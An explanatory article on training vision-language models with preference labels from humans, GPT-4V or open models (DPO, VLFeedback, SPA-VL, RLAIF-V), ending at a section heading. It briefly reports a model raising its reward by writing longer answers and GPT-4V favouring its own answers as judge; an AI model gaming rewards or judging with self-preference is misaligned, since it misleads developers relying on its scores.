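# Open vision-language models and proprietary judges as sources of preference labels

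## How a model's preference labels train a vision-language model

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text. People use VLMs to caption photographs, read documents and answer questions about pictures. After a first stage of training on example conversations, developers often refine a VLM on comparisons, each consisting of two answers to the same question about the same image and a label showing which is better. Human annotators chose the better answer in the first experiments, but since late 2023 another model has often done so. That model, the labeler, may be a stronger proprietary system such as OpenAI's GPT-4V, which outsiders can use only through its owner's service. It may also be an open model, whose weights anyone can download, and it may be no stronger than the student, the model that trains on its labels. Most of this research concerns how much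 the student's gains depend on the labeler and whether a student can become better than its labeler.

### Why a VLM describes things that are not there

LLaVA, an open VLM from 2023, has a common design. An image encoder turns the picture into a grid of feature vectors, a linear layer maps those vectors into the space that a language model uses for words, and the language model writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Most of what the language model has learned comes from text, in which some things are strongly associated with others.

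Suppose a photograph shows a red bicycle against a wall in an otherwise empty street. Asked what is in the photo, a VLM might produce either of these answers:

- A red bicycle leans against a wall, with nobody beside it.
- A red bicycle leans against a wall, with a man beside it.

A hallucination is a statement that the image contradicts or does not support. A model may report a man who isn't in a street photo because streets usually have people in them. *RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) measured how much such associations increase hallucination. It took the ten most common objects in street scenes and compared how often a model wrongly reported them in all test images with how often it did so in street images alone. For LLaVA 1.5, the rate rose from 20.6% to 28.0%. The same comparison for living rooms showed a rise from 25.2% to 41.8% for LLaVA 1.5 and from 8.2% to 19.4% for GPT-4V.

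Training data adds to a vision-language model's errors. In *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) point out that a text-only GPT-4 wrote LLaVA's 150,000 training conversations from captions and object positions, without the images, so some of the answers LLaVA learned to copy were wrong. They also argue that imitation itself causes errors, because whoever writes an example answer does not know what the model can make out in the image, and a model that copies details it cannot make out learns to guess.

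Yu and colleagues fine-tuned their finished RLHF-V model on 1,200 long image descriptions written by GPT-4V. The student then named 1.8 times as many objects per answer, and the share of its answers containing a hallucination rose from 55.5% to 75.3%, slightly above the model's rate before any of their training. Preference comparisons can avoid this problem because both answers can come from the student itself.

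### From two answers to a training step

The bicycle answers become a preference pair once a labeler marks one of them as preferred. An older way to use such pairs is to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score, and then to push the student towards high scores by reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model. Nguyen, Wilson and Dalins (2025), in *Aligning Large Vision-Language Models by Deep Reinforcement Learning and Direct Preference Optimization*, describe it as the simpler and more stable option, though a less flexible one, since it needs ready-made comparisons. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive the loss that the student minimizes instead. With $\rho(y)$ as shorthand for a ratio of two probabilities, it is

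$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad \rho(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

Here $x$ is the input (for a VLM, the image and the question), $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ is the rejected one. The student, with its current weights $\theta$, gives the whole answer $y$ a probability of $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. A frozen reference model, usually a copy of the student from before training, gives it a probability of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$, so $\rho(y)$ is above 1 when training has made an answer more probable. The constant $\beta$ controls how closely the student stays to the reference model. The function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to between 0 and 1, $\log$ is the natural logarithm, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$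 of preference pairs.

A toy student can give only three answers to the bicycle question: "nobody" with probability 0.20, "a man" with 0.40, and a third answer with 0.40. Three adjustable scores, one per answer, set these probabilities. The labeler prefers "nobody" to "a man". At the start the student equals its reference, so both ratios are 1, both logarithms are 0, and the loss is $-\log\sigma(0)=0.693$. With $\beta=0.1$, the gradient is $-0.05$ for the score of "nobody" and $+0.05$ for the score of "a man". One step against the gradient, at an exaggerated learning rate of 10, raises the score of "nobody" by 0.5 and lowers the score of "a man" by 0.5. The probabilities become 0.34 for "nobody", 0.25 for "a man" and 0.41 for the third answer, and the loss falls to 0.644.

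If the labeler had preferred "a man", the same step would have raised that answer from 0.40 to 0.56, because the formula doesn't take into account what was actually on the street.

The loss depends only on how the two answers move relative to each other. If "nobody" slipped from 0.20 to 0.18 while "a man" dropped from 0.40 to 0.20, the loss would still go down. In a real network, all answers share the same weights, so training on a single pair also shifts the probability of many other sentences. This is how a few thousand pairs can change behavior on images outside the training set. Rafailov and colleagues note that the gradient gives more weight to pairs that the student, measured against its reference, currently ranks in the wrong order.

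### The human labels that came first

Sun and colleagues collected 10,000 human comparisons for $3,000 to train LLaVA-RLHF. Crowdworkers saw two answers and chose the one with fewer hallucinations, or the more helpful one if neither had any. The team then trained a reward model on these choices and used it for reinforcement learning. The reward model often missed hallucinations, and the model being trained raised its reward by writing longer answers. To fix these problems, the team also gave the reward model human-written captions of the image and penalized length.

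RLHF-V had annotators correct about 1,400 flawed answers from Muffin, an open VLM, by rewriting only the wrong segments, an average of 2.65 per answer. The rewritten answer became the preferred one and the original the rejected one, and a variant of DPO gave tokens in the corrected segments five times the weight of the rest. On a human-graded test, the share of answers with a hallucination fell from 74.7% to 55.5%. The corrections account for only part of this drop, because the recipe also included training on VQAv2, an older set of human-written questions and answers about images. That training alone lowered the share to 65.1%, half of the total drop.

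The plainest reason why models took over the labeling is cost. *VLFeedback* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024) puts GPT-4V's labels at $0.004 per sample, where one sample covers four answers and three criteria, against $0.50 per sample in LLaVA-RLHF. Sun's own figures imply $0.30, but either way the gap is roughly a hundredfold. Labels also become outdated, because a student's answers change as it trains and comparisons between its old answers describe errors that it may no longer make. *RLAIF-V* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) therefore collects new labels in each of four training rounds, whereas Sun's team had decided against repeated rounds of human labeling, partly because of the cost. The drawback, as Nguyen and colleagues note, is that a model's labels carry that model's own limits and biases.

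### Four choices behind every set of labels

Choosing the labeler, such as GPT-4V or an open model, is only one of the decisions that go into a preference dataset. Its builders must also choose which models write the candidate answers, what the labeler has to decide, and which of the resulting pairs go into training.

| Dataset | Who writes the answers | Who labels | What the labeler decides | Which pairs stay |
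|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-RLHF, Sun and colleagues | the student, sampled again | crowdworkers | which answer hallucinates less, then which helps more | one for each of 10,000 conversations |
| RLHF-V, Yu and colleagues | Muffin, then a human editor | annotators | which segments are wrong, and what should replace them | each flawed answer with its correction |
| VLFeedback, Li and colleagues | at least four of 12 models, GPT-4V among them | GPT-4V | ratings for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics | those with unequal average ratings |
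| RLAIF-V, Yu and colleagues | the student, sampled repeatedly | an open VLM | yes or no for each single claim | at most two per question, with lengths balanced |

Which model writes the answers can affect what the student learns. In RLHF-V, Yu and colleagues divide the difference between a preferred and a rejected answer into three parts: the behavior people want, superficial features that accompany it (such as a favorite word), and random variation in phrasing. DPO trains on all three, so if one model writes most of the preferred answers, a student can lower its loss by picking up that model's style, even if it doesn't describe images any better.

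Comparisons between datasets rarely change one choice at a time. RLHF-V, for instance, trained Muffin on 2,200 of LLaVA-RLHF's rankings in place of its own corrections and found that 200 corrections did about as well. The paper reasonably credits the finer-grained feedback, but the corrections also start from Muffin's own answers, while the rankings compare another model's. Because the datasets differ both in which model wrote the answers and in what the labelers were asked to do, the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from each. The same problem arises when the labelers are models.

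### What it means to surpass the labeler

A claim that a student surpasses its labeler can mean that the student hallucinates less in its own answers, has more general ability (such as reading charts or solving problems from diagrams), or more often identifies the better of two answers. A student can surpass its labeler in one of these ways and not in another. For example, it may write descriptions with fewer hallucinations than its labeler does and still miss errors in descriptions written by others. Only a test of judging, on pairs where people have already decided which answer is better, would show whether the student is the better judge.

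Object HalBench is the usual test for hallucination in a model's own answers. It is based on CHAIR, a measure from *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) that uses COCO, a collection of photographs with labels for the objects in them. The RLHF-V version uses 300 COCO images and eight requests for a detailed description. ChatGPT lists the objects that each description names, and comparing them with the COCO labels shows which are absent from the image. The response-level rate is the share of descriptions that name at least one absent object, counting only descriptions that name any COCO object. The mention-level rate is the share of all object mentions that are false. The two bicycle answers would score 50% at response level (one answer of two) and 33% at mention level (one false mention, the man, out of three).

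CHAIR does not detect wrong colors, counts or positions, and a model can improve its score by saying less. RLHF-V's response-level hallucination rate of 12.2% is slightly lower than GPT-4V's 13.6%, but GPT-4V named 2.1 times as many objects per answer. For this reason, *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) also reports recall, the share of the objects present that a caption mentions. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) still uses CHAIR.

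Sun and colleagues created MMHal-Bench, which has 96 questions on topics such as attributes, counts and spatial relations. It is the only one of the five benchmarks discussed here with a GPT-4 grader. The grader reads a list of object categories and a human-written reference answer, but does not see the image. It rates each response from 0 to 6, and a rating below 3 means a hallucination. Because informative answers also earn higher ratings, a model's score can improve while its hallucination rate worsens. Between the supervised 13B model (13 billion parameters) and its LLaVA-RLHF successor, the score rose from 2.43 to 2.53 and the hallucination rate rose from 55% to 57%. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that short or evasive answers can also score well.

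Researchers disagree about how far to trust the grader. Sun's team found that it agreed with people in 94% of cases on whether two particular models had hallucinated. In RLAIF-V, Yu and colleagues had 100 of its verdicts between pairs of answers checked by people, who accepted 85. The RLHF-V team thought GPT-4 too unreliable and used human assessment for the hallucination rate, so its MMHal-Bench rates are not directly comparable with those in RLAIF-V. MMHal-Bench has 96 questions, so a gap of four percentage points is about four answers.

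MHumanEval combines 50 samples from Object HalBench with the 96 from MMHal-Bench. Human annotators grade the answers, looking for errors of every kind, including errors about positions and numbers. That makes it the most trustworthy of these hallucination tests, although it is still small, with 146 samples.

AMBER is far larger, with more than 15,000 samples. The RLAIF-V experiments use the part that poses questions with fixed answers such as yes or no, so no grading model has to interpret the output. They report accuracy and F1, which combines precision and recall. This part tests whether a model recognizes a false statement put to it, not whether it makes false statements unprompted. In the RLAIF-V results, the RLHF-V model has an accuracy of 72.6%, slightly below the 73.5% of LLaVA 1.5 7B, but its response-level hallucination rate on Object HalBench is much lower, at 12.2% compared with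 54.5% for LLaVA.

These experiments test general ability separately, mainly with MMStar, a set of 1,500 difficult questions from six earlier benchmarks. It covers six core capabilities and is also scored without a grading model. Whether a student "surpasses" its labeler can depend on the test. In RLAIF-V, a 7B student learned from the labels of a 34B open model. The student had a lower response-level hallucination rate than its labeler on Object HalBench (10.5% versus 12.6%), but it also scored lower on MMStar (35.4 versus 51.6).

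## VLFeedback and Silkie: GPT-4V as the labeler

VLFeedback established the practice of training a VLM on a stronger model's judgments. In *Silkie*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4V rate answers to about 80,000 instructions and trained an open model, also called Silkie, on the ratings. Li and colleagues enlarged the dataset in 2024 and reran some of the comparisons. GPT-4V and Silkie both date from 2023, and newer models have long since overtaken them. The experiments are still worth studying because the team tried to find out whether Silkie learned from GPT-4V's ratings or only from its writing.

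### How GPT-4V rated the answers

The 82,385 instructions come from ten existing datasets. Just over half come from LLaVA's training data and from SVIT, a set made in a similar way. The other datasets add documents and logos, medical images, questions with misleading premises and, in the 2024 version, 2,127 red-teaming instructions, which try to draw out biased or harmful answers.

For each instruction, the team randomly drew the answering models from a pool of 12, which included GPT-4V and Qwen-VL-Chat, the open model that later became the student. GPT-4V then received the image, the instruction, four answers and written guidelines in one request. It rated each answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, faithfulness and ethics, with a short justification for each rating. The team averaged each answer's ratings and paired any two answers with different averages. Four answers form six possible pairs,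 so the instructions could have yielded about 494,000 pairs. The dataset has 399,400, and ties probably account for most of the missing fifth.

Because the three ratings are averaged, faithfulness to the image counts for only a third of the verdict. An answer rated 5 for helpfulness, 3 for faithfulness and 5 for ethics averages 4.33 and beats an answer rated 2, 5 and 5, which averages 4.0. The ethics rating rarely affects which answer wins outside the red-teaming part, since most models score close to 5. The helpfulness and faithfulness ratings have nearly the same distribution, and Li and colleagues suspect that an answer's apparent helpfulness influenced its faithfulness rating. They also concede that a plain average may not be the best way to combine the criteria.

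The paper's cost figure of $0.004 per instruction is probably too low. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists gpt-4-vision-preview, the model used for labeling, at $10 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. At that price, $0.004 covers about 130 output tokens and no input. In the published examples, GPT-4V wrote at least 60 words of justification for a single answer, so the text for four answers would cost about a cent, not counting the image and the guidelines. The paper elsewhere puts the cost at 1/45 of human labeling, which also comes to about a cent if a human label costs $0.50. A total of a few cents seems more plausible, which is still around a tenth of the human price or less.

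### How well the labels matched human judgement

To check the labels, the team gave volunteers the same guidelines as GPT-4V and asked them which of two answers was better overall. On 200 randomly drawn comparisons, the volunteers agreed with GPT-4V 76% of the time, as often as they agreed with each other. On 200 comparisons from the red-teaming part, they agreed with GPT-4V 71% of the time and with each other 69% of the time. The paper's first version reported 83.1% agreement on only 100 comparisons. With samples this small, the true rates could easily be six points higher or lower.

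Li and colleagues conclude that GPT-4V can replace human annotators. The results support this for overall preference, but don't establish that GPT-4V read the images as accurately as a person would. Annotators may disagree because two answers are about equally good or because GPT-4V misread the image, and both lower the agreement rate by the same amount. In training, however, differences in taste tend to cancel out over 400,000 pairs, while a systematic misreading biases the student model in the same direction every time.

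The paper includes two cases in which every annotator disagreed with GPT-4V. In the first, the question was whether an analog clock with a white frame was on the wall. It was, but GPT-4V scored the answer denying this 5 out of 5 on all three criteria. It scored the correct answer 1 for faithfulness but 5 for helpfulness. DPO on this pair trains the student to deny an object that is in the picture.

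In the second case, the question was about the main objects in a photo of cattle in a barn. One answer called them "a cow and a calf, both standing in a barn" and got the lowest rating for both helpfulness and faithfulness, because GPT-4V found no calf in the image. The other answer was a long, rambling description that wrongly called the photo black and white and mentioned ear tags that the annotators considered invented. GPT-4V noted the color error in its justification, but its ratings for this answer still averaged 4.0, compared with 2.33 for the short one.

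A wrong faithfulness judgement lowered the helpfulness rating in the barn example but not in the clock example, so GPT-4V did not apply the criteria consistently. Two hand-picked examples can't show how common this inconsistency was. Li and colleagues list a possible preference for "verbose yet inaccurate responses" as a limitation of their dataset.

### GPT-4V's ratings of its own answers

GPT-4V gave its own answers an average score of 4.70. The next model, LLaVA 1.5 7B, averaged 3.95, and Qwen-VL-Chat averaged 3.90. In both versions of the paper, the team acknowledges that GPT-4V's lead may partly reflect a bias towards its own characteristics and detailed answers.

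This ranking does not show whether GPT-4V favours its own answers, because it was much stronger than the open models and a fair judge would also have ranked it first. In tests by Yu and colleagues that did not use GPT-4V as a judge, it hallucinated far less than Qwen-VL-Chat and scored much higher on MMStar. Bias may still have widened its lead. Measuring this would require human ratings of the same answers, grouped by the model that wrote them. The agreement check is too small for this. If the team drew all models equally often, GPT-4V answered a third of the instructions and wrote one of the answers in a sixth of the pairs, so only about 33 of the 200 comparisons would involve it.

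The rest of the ranking is also too unstable to use as a standard of comparison. LLaVA 1.5 13B ranked second in the first version, with an average of 3.98, and tenth in the later one, with 3.06. The new red-teaming instructions make up less than 3% of the dataset, too small a share to explain a drop of that size.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) give more direct evidence of self-preference in *SPA-VL*, a separate project. They used GPT-4V to compare its own answers with those of models they had trained. They report that when two answers were equally helpful, GPT-4V tended to pick its own instead of calling a tie. They don't quantify this tendency, and in VLFeedback GPT-4V rated answers rather than picking winners. Still, slightly higher ratings for its own answers would be enough to turn near-ties into preference pairs that teach GPT-4V's style.

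### What Silkie gained, and from what

The team trained Qwen-VL-Chat with DPO for three passes over the pairs, which took less than 20 hours on 16 GPUs. They tested the trained model on MMHal-Bench and on four benchmarks of general ability. MME consists of yes-or-no questions. Its perception part, with a maximum score of 2,000, covers skills such as reading text and recognizing landmarks, and its cognition part, with a maximum of 800, covers arithmetic, translation and code. MM-Vet uses open questions that combine several skills, and GPT-4 grades the answers. MathVista contains mathematical problems with figures, and MMMU contains college-level exam questions with images.

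The table compares Silkie with the model it was trained from and with three alternatives that Li and colleagues trained from that same model. Higher scores are better throughout.

| Training | MME perception | MME cognition | MMHal-Bench | MM-Vet | MathVista | MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (Qwen-VL-Chat) | 1439.1 | 362.5 | 2.89 | 45.7 | 40.0 | 35.9 |
| DPO on GPT-4V's ratings (Silkie) | 1539.6 | 397.1 | 3.02 | 49.9 | 42.5 | 37.4 |
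| DPO, longest answer always preferred | 1333.5 | 343.6 | 2.73 | 46.8 | 37.4 | 34.2 |
| DPO, GPT-4V's answer always preferred | 1210.0 | 248.6 | 2.76 | 45.9 | 37.7 | 32.8 |
| fine-tuning on GPT-4V's answers | 1582.5 | 333.6 | 3.30 | 50.7 | 38.9 | 34.3 |

Silkie improved on all six measures. Within MME, the gains were clearest in reading text, fine-grained recognition such as identifying artworks, and reasoning about code, while recognition of colors and positions changed less. DPO on the same pairs also improved two versions of LLaVA-NeXT, a newer open model, on most of six benchmarks, though both scored slightly lower on MMMU. Their MMHal-Bench scores rose from 2.98 to 3.31 for one and from 2.67 to 2.97 for the other.

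The "Longest as Best" control tests whether GPT-4V mostly rewarded length. If it did, training on labels that always prefer the longest answer should produce a student similar to Silkie, and no judge would be necessary. That student did worse than the untrained model on five of the six measures. Silkie's answers on MMHal-Bench also grew only from 22.3 to 27.3 words on average. Length bias may well have affected individual labels, as in the barn example, but it can't account for the gains.

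"GPT-4V as Best" is the more important control. It uses GPT-4V as a writer but not as a judge, automatically labeling GPT-4V's answer as preferred and another model's answer as rejected. Silkie beat the model trained on these pairs on every measure, so GPT-4V's ratings improved training beyond what its answers alone achieved.

It is hard to say how much they added, because the most striking number, the fall in MME perception from 1439.1 to 1210.0, is less informative than it looks. MME instructs the model to answer yes or no, and Li and colleagues report that this student tended to write detailed answers instead. It lost points for ignoring the format, so the lower score isn't evidence that it recognized less in the images. In the first version of the paper, the same control raised perception slightly, from 1440.5 to 1460.9. Silkie was far ahead in both versions, so the ranking of the two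 methods is more trustworthy than the fall.

The style problem from RLHF-V plausibly explains the ranking, since under this rule the preferred answer always comes from the same model. The training curves fit this explanation. Under both fixed rules, the gap between the student's implicit rewards for preferred and rejected answers kept widening, whereas training on the rated pairs converged. The rated pairs also include some in which neither answer is GPT-4V's, so its style can't reveal the label. The control doesn't separate the benefit of this variety from the benefit of accurate judgements. A comparison with pairs from the same mix of models but with randomly assigned labels would have separated them.

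Plain fine-tuning on GPT-4V's answers is a stronger baseline. It beat Silkie on MME perception, MM-Vet and MMHal-Bench, which measures hallucination, but scored below the untrained model on the other three tests. GPT-4 grades MMHal-Bench and MM-Vet and might give higher scores to answers written like GPT-4V's, but this can't explain the lead on MME perception, where the answers are yes or no. The case for preference labels over imitation thus rests on cognition, mathematics and exam questions, where only Silkie improved.

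### The comparison with human labels

Li and colleagues also compared their labels with the human corrections of RLHF-V. They trained one copy of Qwen-VL-Chat on the 1,400 human-corrected pairs and another on 1,400 pairs from VLFeedback, each made up of the highest-rated and lowest-rated answers to a prompt. Training on the GPT-4V labels clearly raised the MME perception score, raised the MM-Vet score somewhat, and left the MME cognition and MMHal-Bench scores about the same. Training on the human labels raised the MMHal-Bench score but lowered the MME cognition and MM-Vet scores.

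The paper treats this as a success for AI labels, and in breadth it is. The human labels did better on hallucination, which the annotators had set out to reduce. The two datasets also differ in their questions, answering models and kinds of labels, so the experiment can't show whether GPT-4V or people label better. A fair test would have people and GPT-4V rate the same answers, then train one student model on each set of ratings. The paper attributes the losses to RLHF-V's narrow range of tasks, which has more to do with the questions than the labelers.

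The result is also hard to reconcile with the team's scaling experiment. When they trained on growing shares of VLFeedback, performance barely changed until they used more than a fifth of it. The MM-Vet score was 45.7 before training, 45.1 with a fifth of the data, and 49.9 with all of it. The 1,400 prompts are under 2% of the dataset, but training on them produced visible gains. One likely reason is that the small set contained only the best and worst answers to each prompt, where the labels are most reliable, while the full set includes many pairs of answers that are close in quality.

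### Whether Silkie surpassed its judge

Yu and colleagues provide the comparison with GPT-4V itself, testing it alongside Silkie and Silkie's base model. Their MMHal-Bench scores differ from those Li's team reported for the same models, so scores are only comparable within one study.

| Test | Qwen-VL-Chat | Silkie | GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object HalBench, response-level hallucination (%, lower is better) | 40.4 | 27.1 | 13.6 |
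| Object HalBench, mention-level hallucination (%, lower is better) | 20.7 | 13.4 | 7.3 |
| MHumanEval, answers with a hallucination (%, lower is better) | 61.0 | 54.1 | 45.9 |
| MMHal-Bench, hallucination rate (%, lower is better) | 38.5 | 32.3 | 28.1 |
| AMBER, accuracy (%) | 81.9 | 82.2 | 83.4 |
| AMBER, F1 | 86.4 | 87.6 | 87.4 |
| MMStar | 34.5 | 33.6 | 50.4 |

Silkie closed about half of the gap to its judge, GPT-4V, in its written answers. Its hallucination rate on Object HalBench fell from 40.4% to 27.1%, compared with 13.6% for GPT-4V, and the human-graded MHumanEval shows nearly the same proportion. Silkie beat GPT-4V only on AMBER's F1 score, by 0.2 points, and trailed it on AMBER's accuracy.

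On MMStar, Silkie came no closer to GPT-4V in general ability, scoring 0.9 points below its base model. That loss is small enough to be chance, but it tempers the gains that Li's team measured on MathVista and MMMU. Yu and colleagues built the RefoMB benchmark to compare models' free-form answers with GPT-4V's. Graders found Silkie more trustworthy than GPT-4V on 38.9% of the 99 questions and the base model more trustworthy on 40.9%, a difference of two answers. None of these benchmarks measures how well Silkie judges other models' answers, so they don't show how much of GPT-4V's skill as a judge it learned.

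### SPA-VL and the order of the answers

DPO on the full VLFeedback dataset made no significant difference to safety because so few of its pairs concern harmful requests. Safety improved only when the team trained a separate model on the red-teaming part. Zhang and colleagues built SPA-VL solely to improve safety. It has 100,788 samples, each with an image, a question, a preferred answer and a rejected one. The questions cover topics such as fraud, privacy and illegal activities. The answers come from 12 models, and GPT-4V chose between them based on harmlessness and helpfulness.

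They guarded against position bias, a judge's tendency to favor an answer because it comes first or last, by having GPT-4V judge every pair twice with the answers in swapped order. They kept only pairs that received the same verdict both times and discarded ties. VLFeedback put four answers into a single request, which cannot show whether their order affected the ratings.

People checked 530 pairs for each of three types of question and agreed with GPT-4V's choice in 94% to 98% of cases. The swapping probably raised this rate by removing doubtful pairs. The task was also easier because Zhang and colleagues deliberately drew the two answers in each pair from models with different safety records. A separate safety classifier flagged 42.2% of the rejected answers as unsafe, but only 11.7% of the preferred ones.

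After DPO on 30,000 of these samples, the classifier flagged none of LLaVA 1.5 7B's answers as unsafe on the team's own test of 265 questions, compared with 44.2% before. But the training also lowered the model's F1 score on POPE, a yes-or-no test about which objects an image contains, from 85.9 to 78.6.

SPA-VL also claims that a student surpassed its judge. The student, trained by reinforcement learning on about 90,000 samples, won 71% of helpfulness comparisons with GPT-4V, as judged by GPT-4V itself. This is notable because GPT-4V tends to favor its own answers in close comparisons, but the result is narrow. The test used 265 questions built around sensitive topics and counted only cases in which both answers were safe. A cautious refusal by GPT-4V would count as safe and lose on helpfulness.

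### The case for a proprietary judge, and its price

The best argument for using GPT-4V was that a single judge with one set of written guidelines could rate answers to questions about street scenes, X-rays and scanned documents, as well as responses to attempts to extract harmful advice. Methods aimed only at hallucination tended to damage other abilities. For example, POVID, which makes rejected answers by inserting false statements into good ones, lowered LLaVA 1.5's MME perception score from 1510.7 to 1423.9, and LLaVA-RLHF's score fell about as much from that of its own starting model. Silkie improved on every benchmark that Li's team tried.

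The method also required little engineering. The team wrote guidelines, paid for GPT-4V requests and averaged the scores, without training a reward model or breaking answers down into parts. GPT-4V had no obvious open substitute in 2023. Yu and colleagues, who later argued for open labelers, accept that replacing the proprietary judge with a weaker open one gives unsatisfactory labels. They had to change the labeling method to make open models work, and their direct comparison with VLFeedback comes from that later experiment.

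They object that labels from a much stronger model mainly transfer that model's ability to the student, which closes a gap for now but doesn't teach the field how to produce good labels when no stronger model exists. Silkie's results fit this description fairly well, since its performance moved towards GPT-4V's but stayed well below it. Developers of the strongest model have no stronger model to label their data, so this method doesn't help them.

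A proprietary judge is also subject to its owner's rules. GPT-4V refused to judge some of the harmful material in SPA-VL, so Zhang and colleagues sent those cases to Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision. Another company's model therefore labeled the most sensitive part of a dataset presented as GPT-4V's preferences.

OpenAI no longer offers gpt-4-vision-preview, the model that labeled VLFeedback. It announced the model's retirement in June 2024 and shut it down on December 6 of that year, a few weeks after Li's team presented the dataset at a conference. OpenAI recommended GPT-4o as the replacement, and has scheduled the shutdown of its remaining GPT-4o snapshots for January 14, 2027. The company now warns that it may withdraw preview models, which GPT-4V was by name, with as little as two weeks' notice.

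Anyone can still train on the published ratings. But nobody can rerun GPT-4V on the same answers in a different order, or measure how often it would repeat its ratings. New answers, including those from a student model that has changed during training, would need a different judge, whose ratings may not be on the same scale.

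## RLAIF-V 7B: labels from a 34B open model

Yu and colleagues designed RLAIF-V to give the labeler an easier task, because an open model gives poor labels if it simply replaces GPT-4V. The labeler judges whether one short statement about an image is true, rather than which of two answers is better, and a fixed rule turns those judgments into preference pairs.

In the main experiment, the student is LLaVA 1.5 7B and the labeler is LLaVA-NeXT 34B, a later and much larger model from the same family.

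### How an answer gets its score

The student first answers the same question about the same image several times, using the same sampling settings but a different random seed each time. The answers therefore share a style and differ mainly in their claims.

A text-only language model then splits each answer into claims, which are single factual statements that make sense on their own. It is instructed to leave out opinions. The same model rewrites each claim as a yes-or-no question, keeping any "not" or "no" in the claim. Yu and colleagues use Llama 3 8B for both tasks, after fine-tuning it on 2,000 examples of each task from Llama 3 70B. Both models are open, so no step depends on a proprietary service.

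The labeler receives the image and one question at a time. What counts is the probability it gives to answering "yes", $p_{\text{yes}}$, and to answering "no", $p_{\text{no}}$. These need not add up to 1, because the labeler could also start its answer with some other word. If "no" is more probable than "yes", the claim counts as rejected. An answer $y$ with claims $c_1,\dots,c_m$ gets the score

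$$S(y) = -\,\#\{\,j : p_{\text{no}}(c_j) > p_{\text{yes}}(c_j)\,\},$$

which is minus the number of rejected claims. The best possible score is 0.

Take the photo of the red bicycle leaning against a wall in an empty street. Suppose the student writes: "A red bicycle with a front basket leans against a brick wall. A man is standing next to it. The scene feels peaceful." The last sentence is an opinion, so it produces no claim. With invented probabilities, the other claims might fare like this:

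| Question to the labeler | $p_{\text{yes}}$ | $p_{\text{no}}$ | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the bicycle red? | 0.96 | 0.03 | no |
| Does the bicycle have a front basket? | 0.41 | 0.52 | yes |
| Is the bicycle leaning against a wall? | 0.94 | 0.04 | no |
| Is the wall made of brick? | 0.58 | 0.37 | no |
| Is a man standing next to the bicycle? | 0.09 | 0.88 | yes |

Two rejected claims give a score of −2. The labeler rejected the claim about the basket by a narrow margin and the claim about the man with near certainty, but both rejections count the same. If the bicycle does have a basket, the score is one point too low.

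A second sample might read, "A red bicycle leans against a wall, and a man is standing next to it." Only the man is rejected here, so this answer scores −1 and beats the first. DPO on this pair can't teach the student to leave the man out, since both answers mention him. If anything, it teaches the student to stop mentioning the basket. The student learns to leave the man out from pairs in which the preferred answer doesn't mention him. RLAIF-V only requires a preferred answer to contain fewer rejected claims than its partner, so it can still be wrong.

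Leaving things out costs nothing under this rule. "This is a bicycle" also scores 0, the same as a long and flawless description.

### From scores to four rounds of training

Any two answers to the same question can form a pair if their scores differ, and the higher-scoring answer is the preferred one. The team keeps at most two randomly chosen pairs per question, which lowered performance only slightly. They also balance the lengths of preferred and rejected answers. Counting rejected claims favors short answers because each extra claim could be rejected, so without balancing, the student could lower its loss just by writing less.

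The questions come from existing datasets covering everyday photographs, film stills, landmarks and text in images, along with requests for long descriptions. Each round uses 4,000 questions and produces at most 8,000 pairs. Training makes four DPO passes over these pairs, with $\beta=0.1$. The updated student then answers the next 4,000 questions, and the same labeler scores the new answers. The four rounds use 16,000 questions and at most 32,000 pairs in total.

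The result is RLAIF-V 7B. On Object HalBench its response-level hallucination rate is 10.5%, down from 54.5% for LLaVA 1.5 7B before training.

### Four sets of labels compared

To test the labels' quality, Yu and colleagues trained LLaVA 1.5 7B on RLAIF-V's pairs and, separately, on three alternatives: VLFeedback, pairs labeled with the RLAIF-V method by a smaller 12B open model, and pairs from a self-rewarding approach, in which an open model gave each answer one overall score. The RLAIF-V and VLFeedback models trained on the same amount of data. People also checked samples of the pairs.

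| Labels | Labeler | What the labeler decides | Human agreement (%) | Student's Object HalBench rate (%, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | LLaVA-NeXT 34B | yes or no for each claim | 96.7 | 20.6 |
| RLAIF-V, smaller labeler | a 12B open model | yes or no for each claim | 90.0 | 33.0 |
| VLFeedback | GPT-4V | three ratings per answer, averaged | 92.3 | 37.9 |
| Whole-answer scoring | an open model | one overall score per answer | 66.7 | 53.1 |

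The rates are response-level and comparable only within this experiment. The finished RLAIF-V 7B reaches 10.5%, so the 20.6% presumably comes from a shorter training run.

Claim-by-claim labels also came out ahead of whole-answer labels on AMBER, but the ranking of all four from Object HalBench doesn't fully hold there.

The clearest result in the table is that whole-answer scoring failed. It lowered the student's rate only from 54.5% to 53.1%, while claim-by-claim scoring lowered it to 20.6%. The two runs differed only in the evaluation step, so neither the source of the answers nor the student can explain the gap.

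Even so, splitting the answer wasn't the only change to the evaluation step. The whole-answer prompt is long and covers both helpfulness and trustworthiness, whereas the claim questions cover only truth. Part of the gain could therefore come from dropping helpfulness. Having the labeler count the false statements in a full answer would have separated the two effects. The gap is so wide that splitting probably accounts for a good deal of it, but the experiment doesn't show how much.

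The two RLAIF-V rows use the same method, but the student's rate was 12.4 points lower with the 34B labeler than with the 12B one. If the rest of the setup was also the same, this is the closest comparison in the table to a test of the labeler alone, and the choice of labeler mattered a lot, even with the claim-by-claim scoring that made open labelers usable.

### What the agreement rates measure

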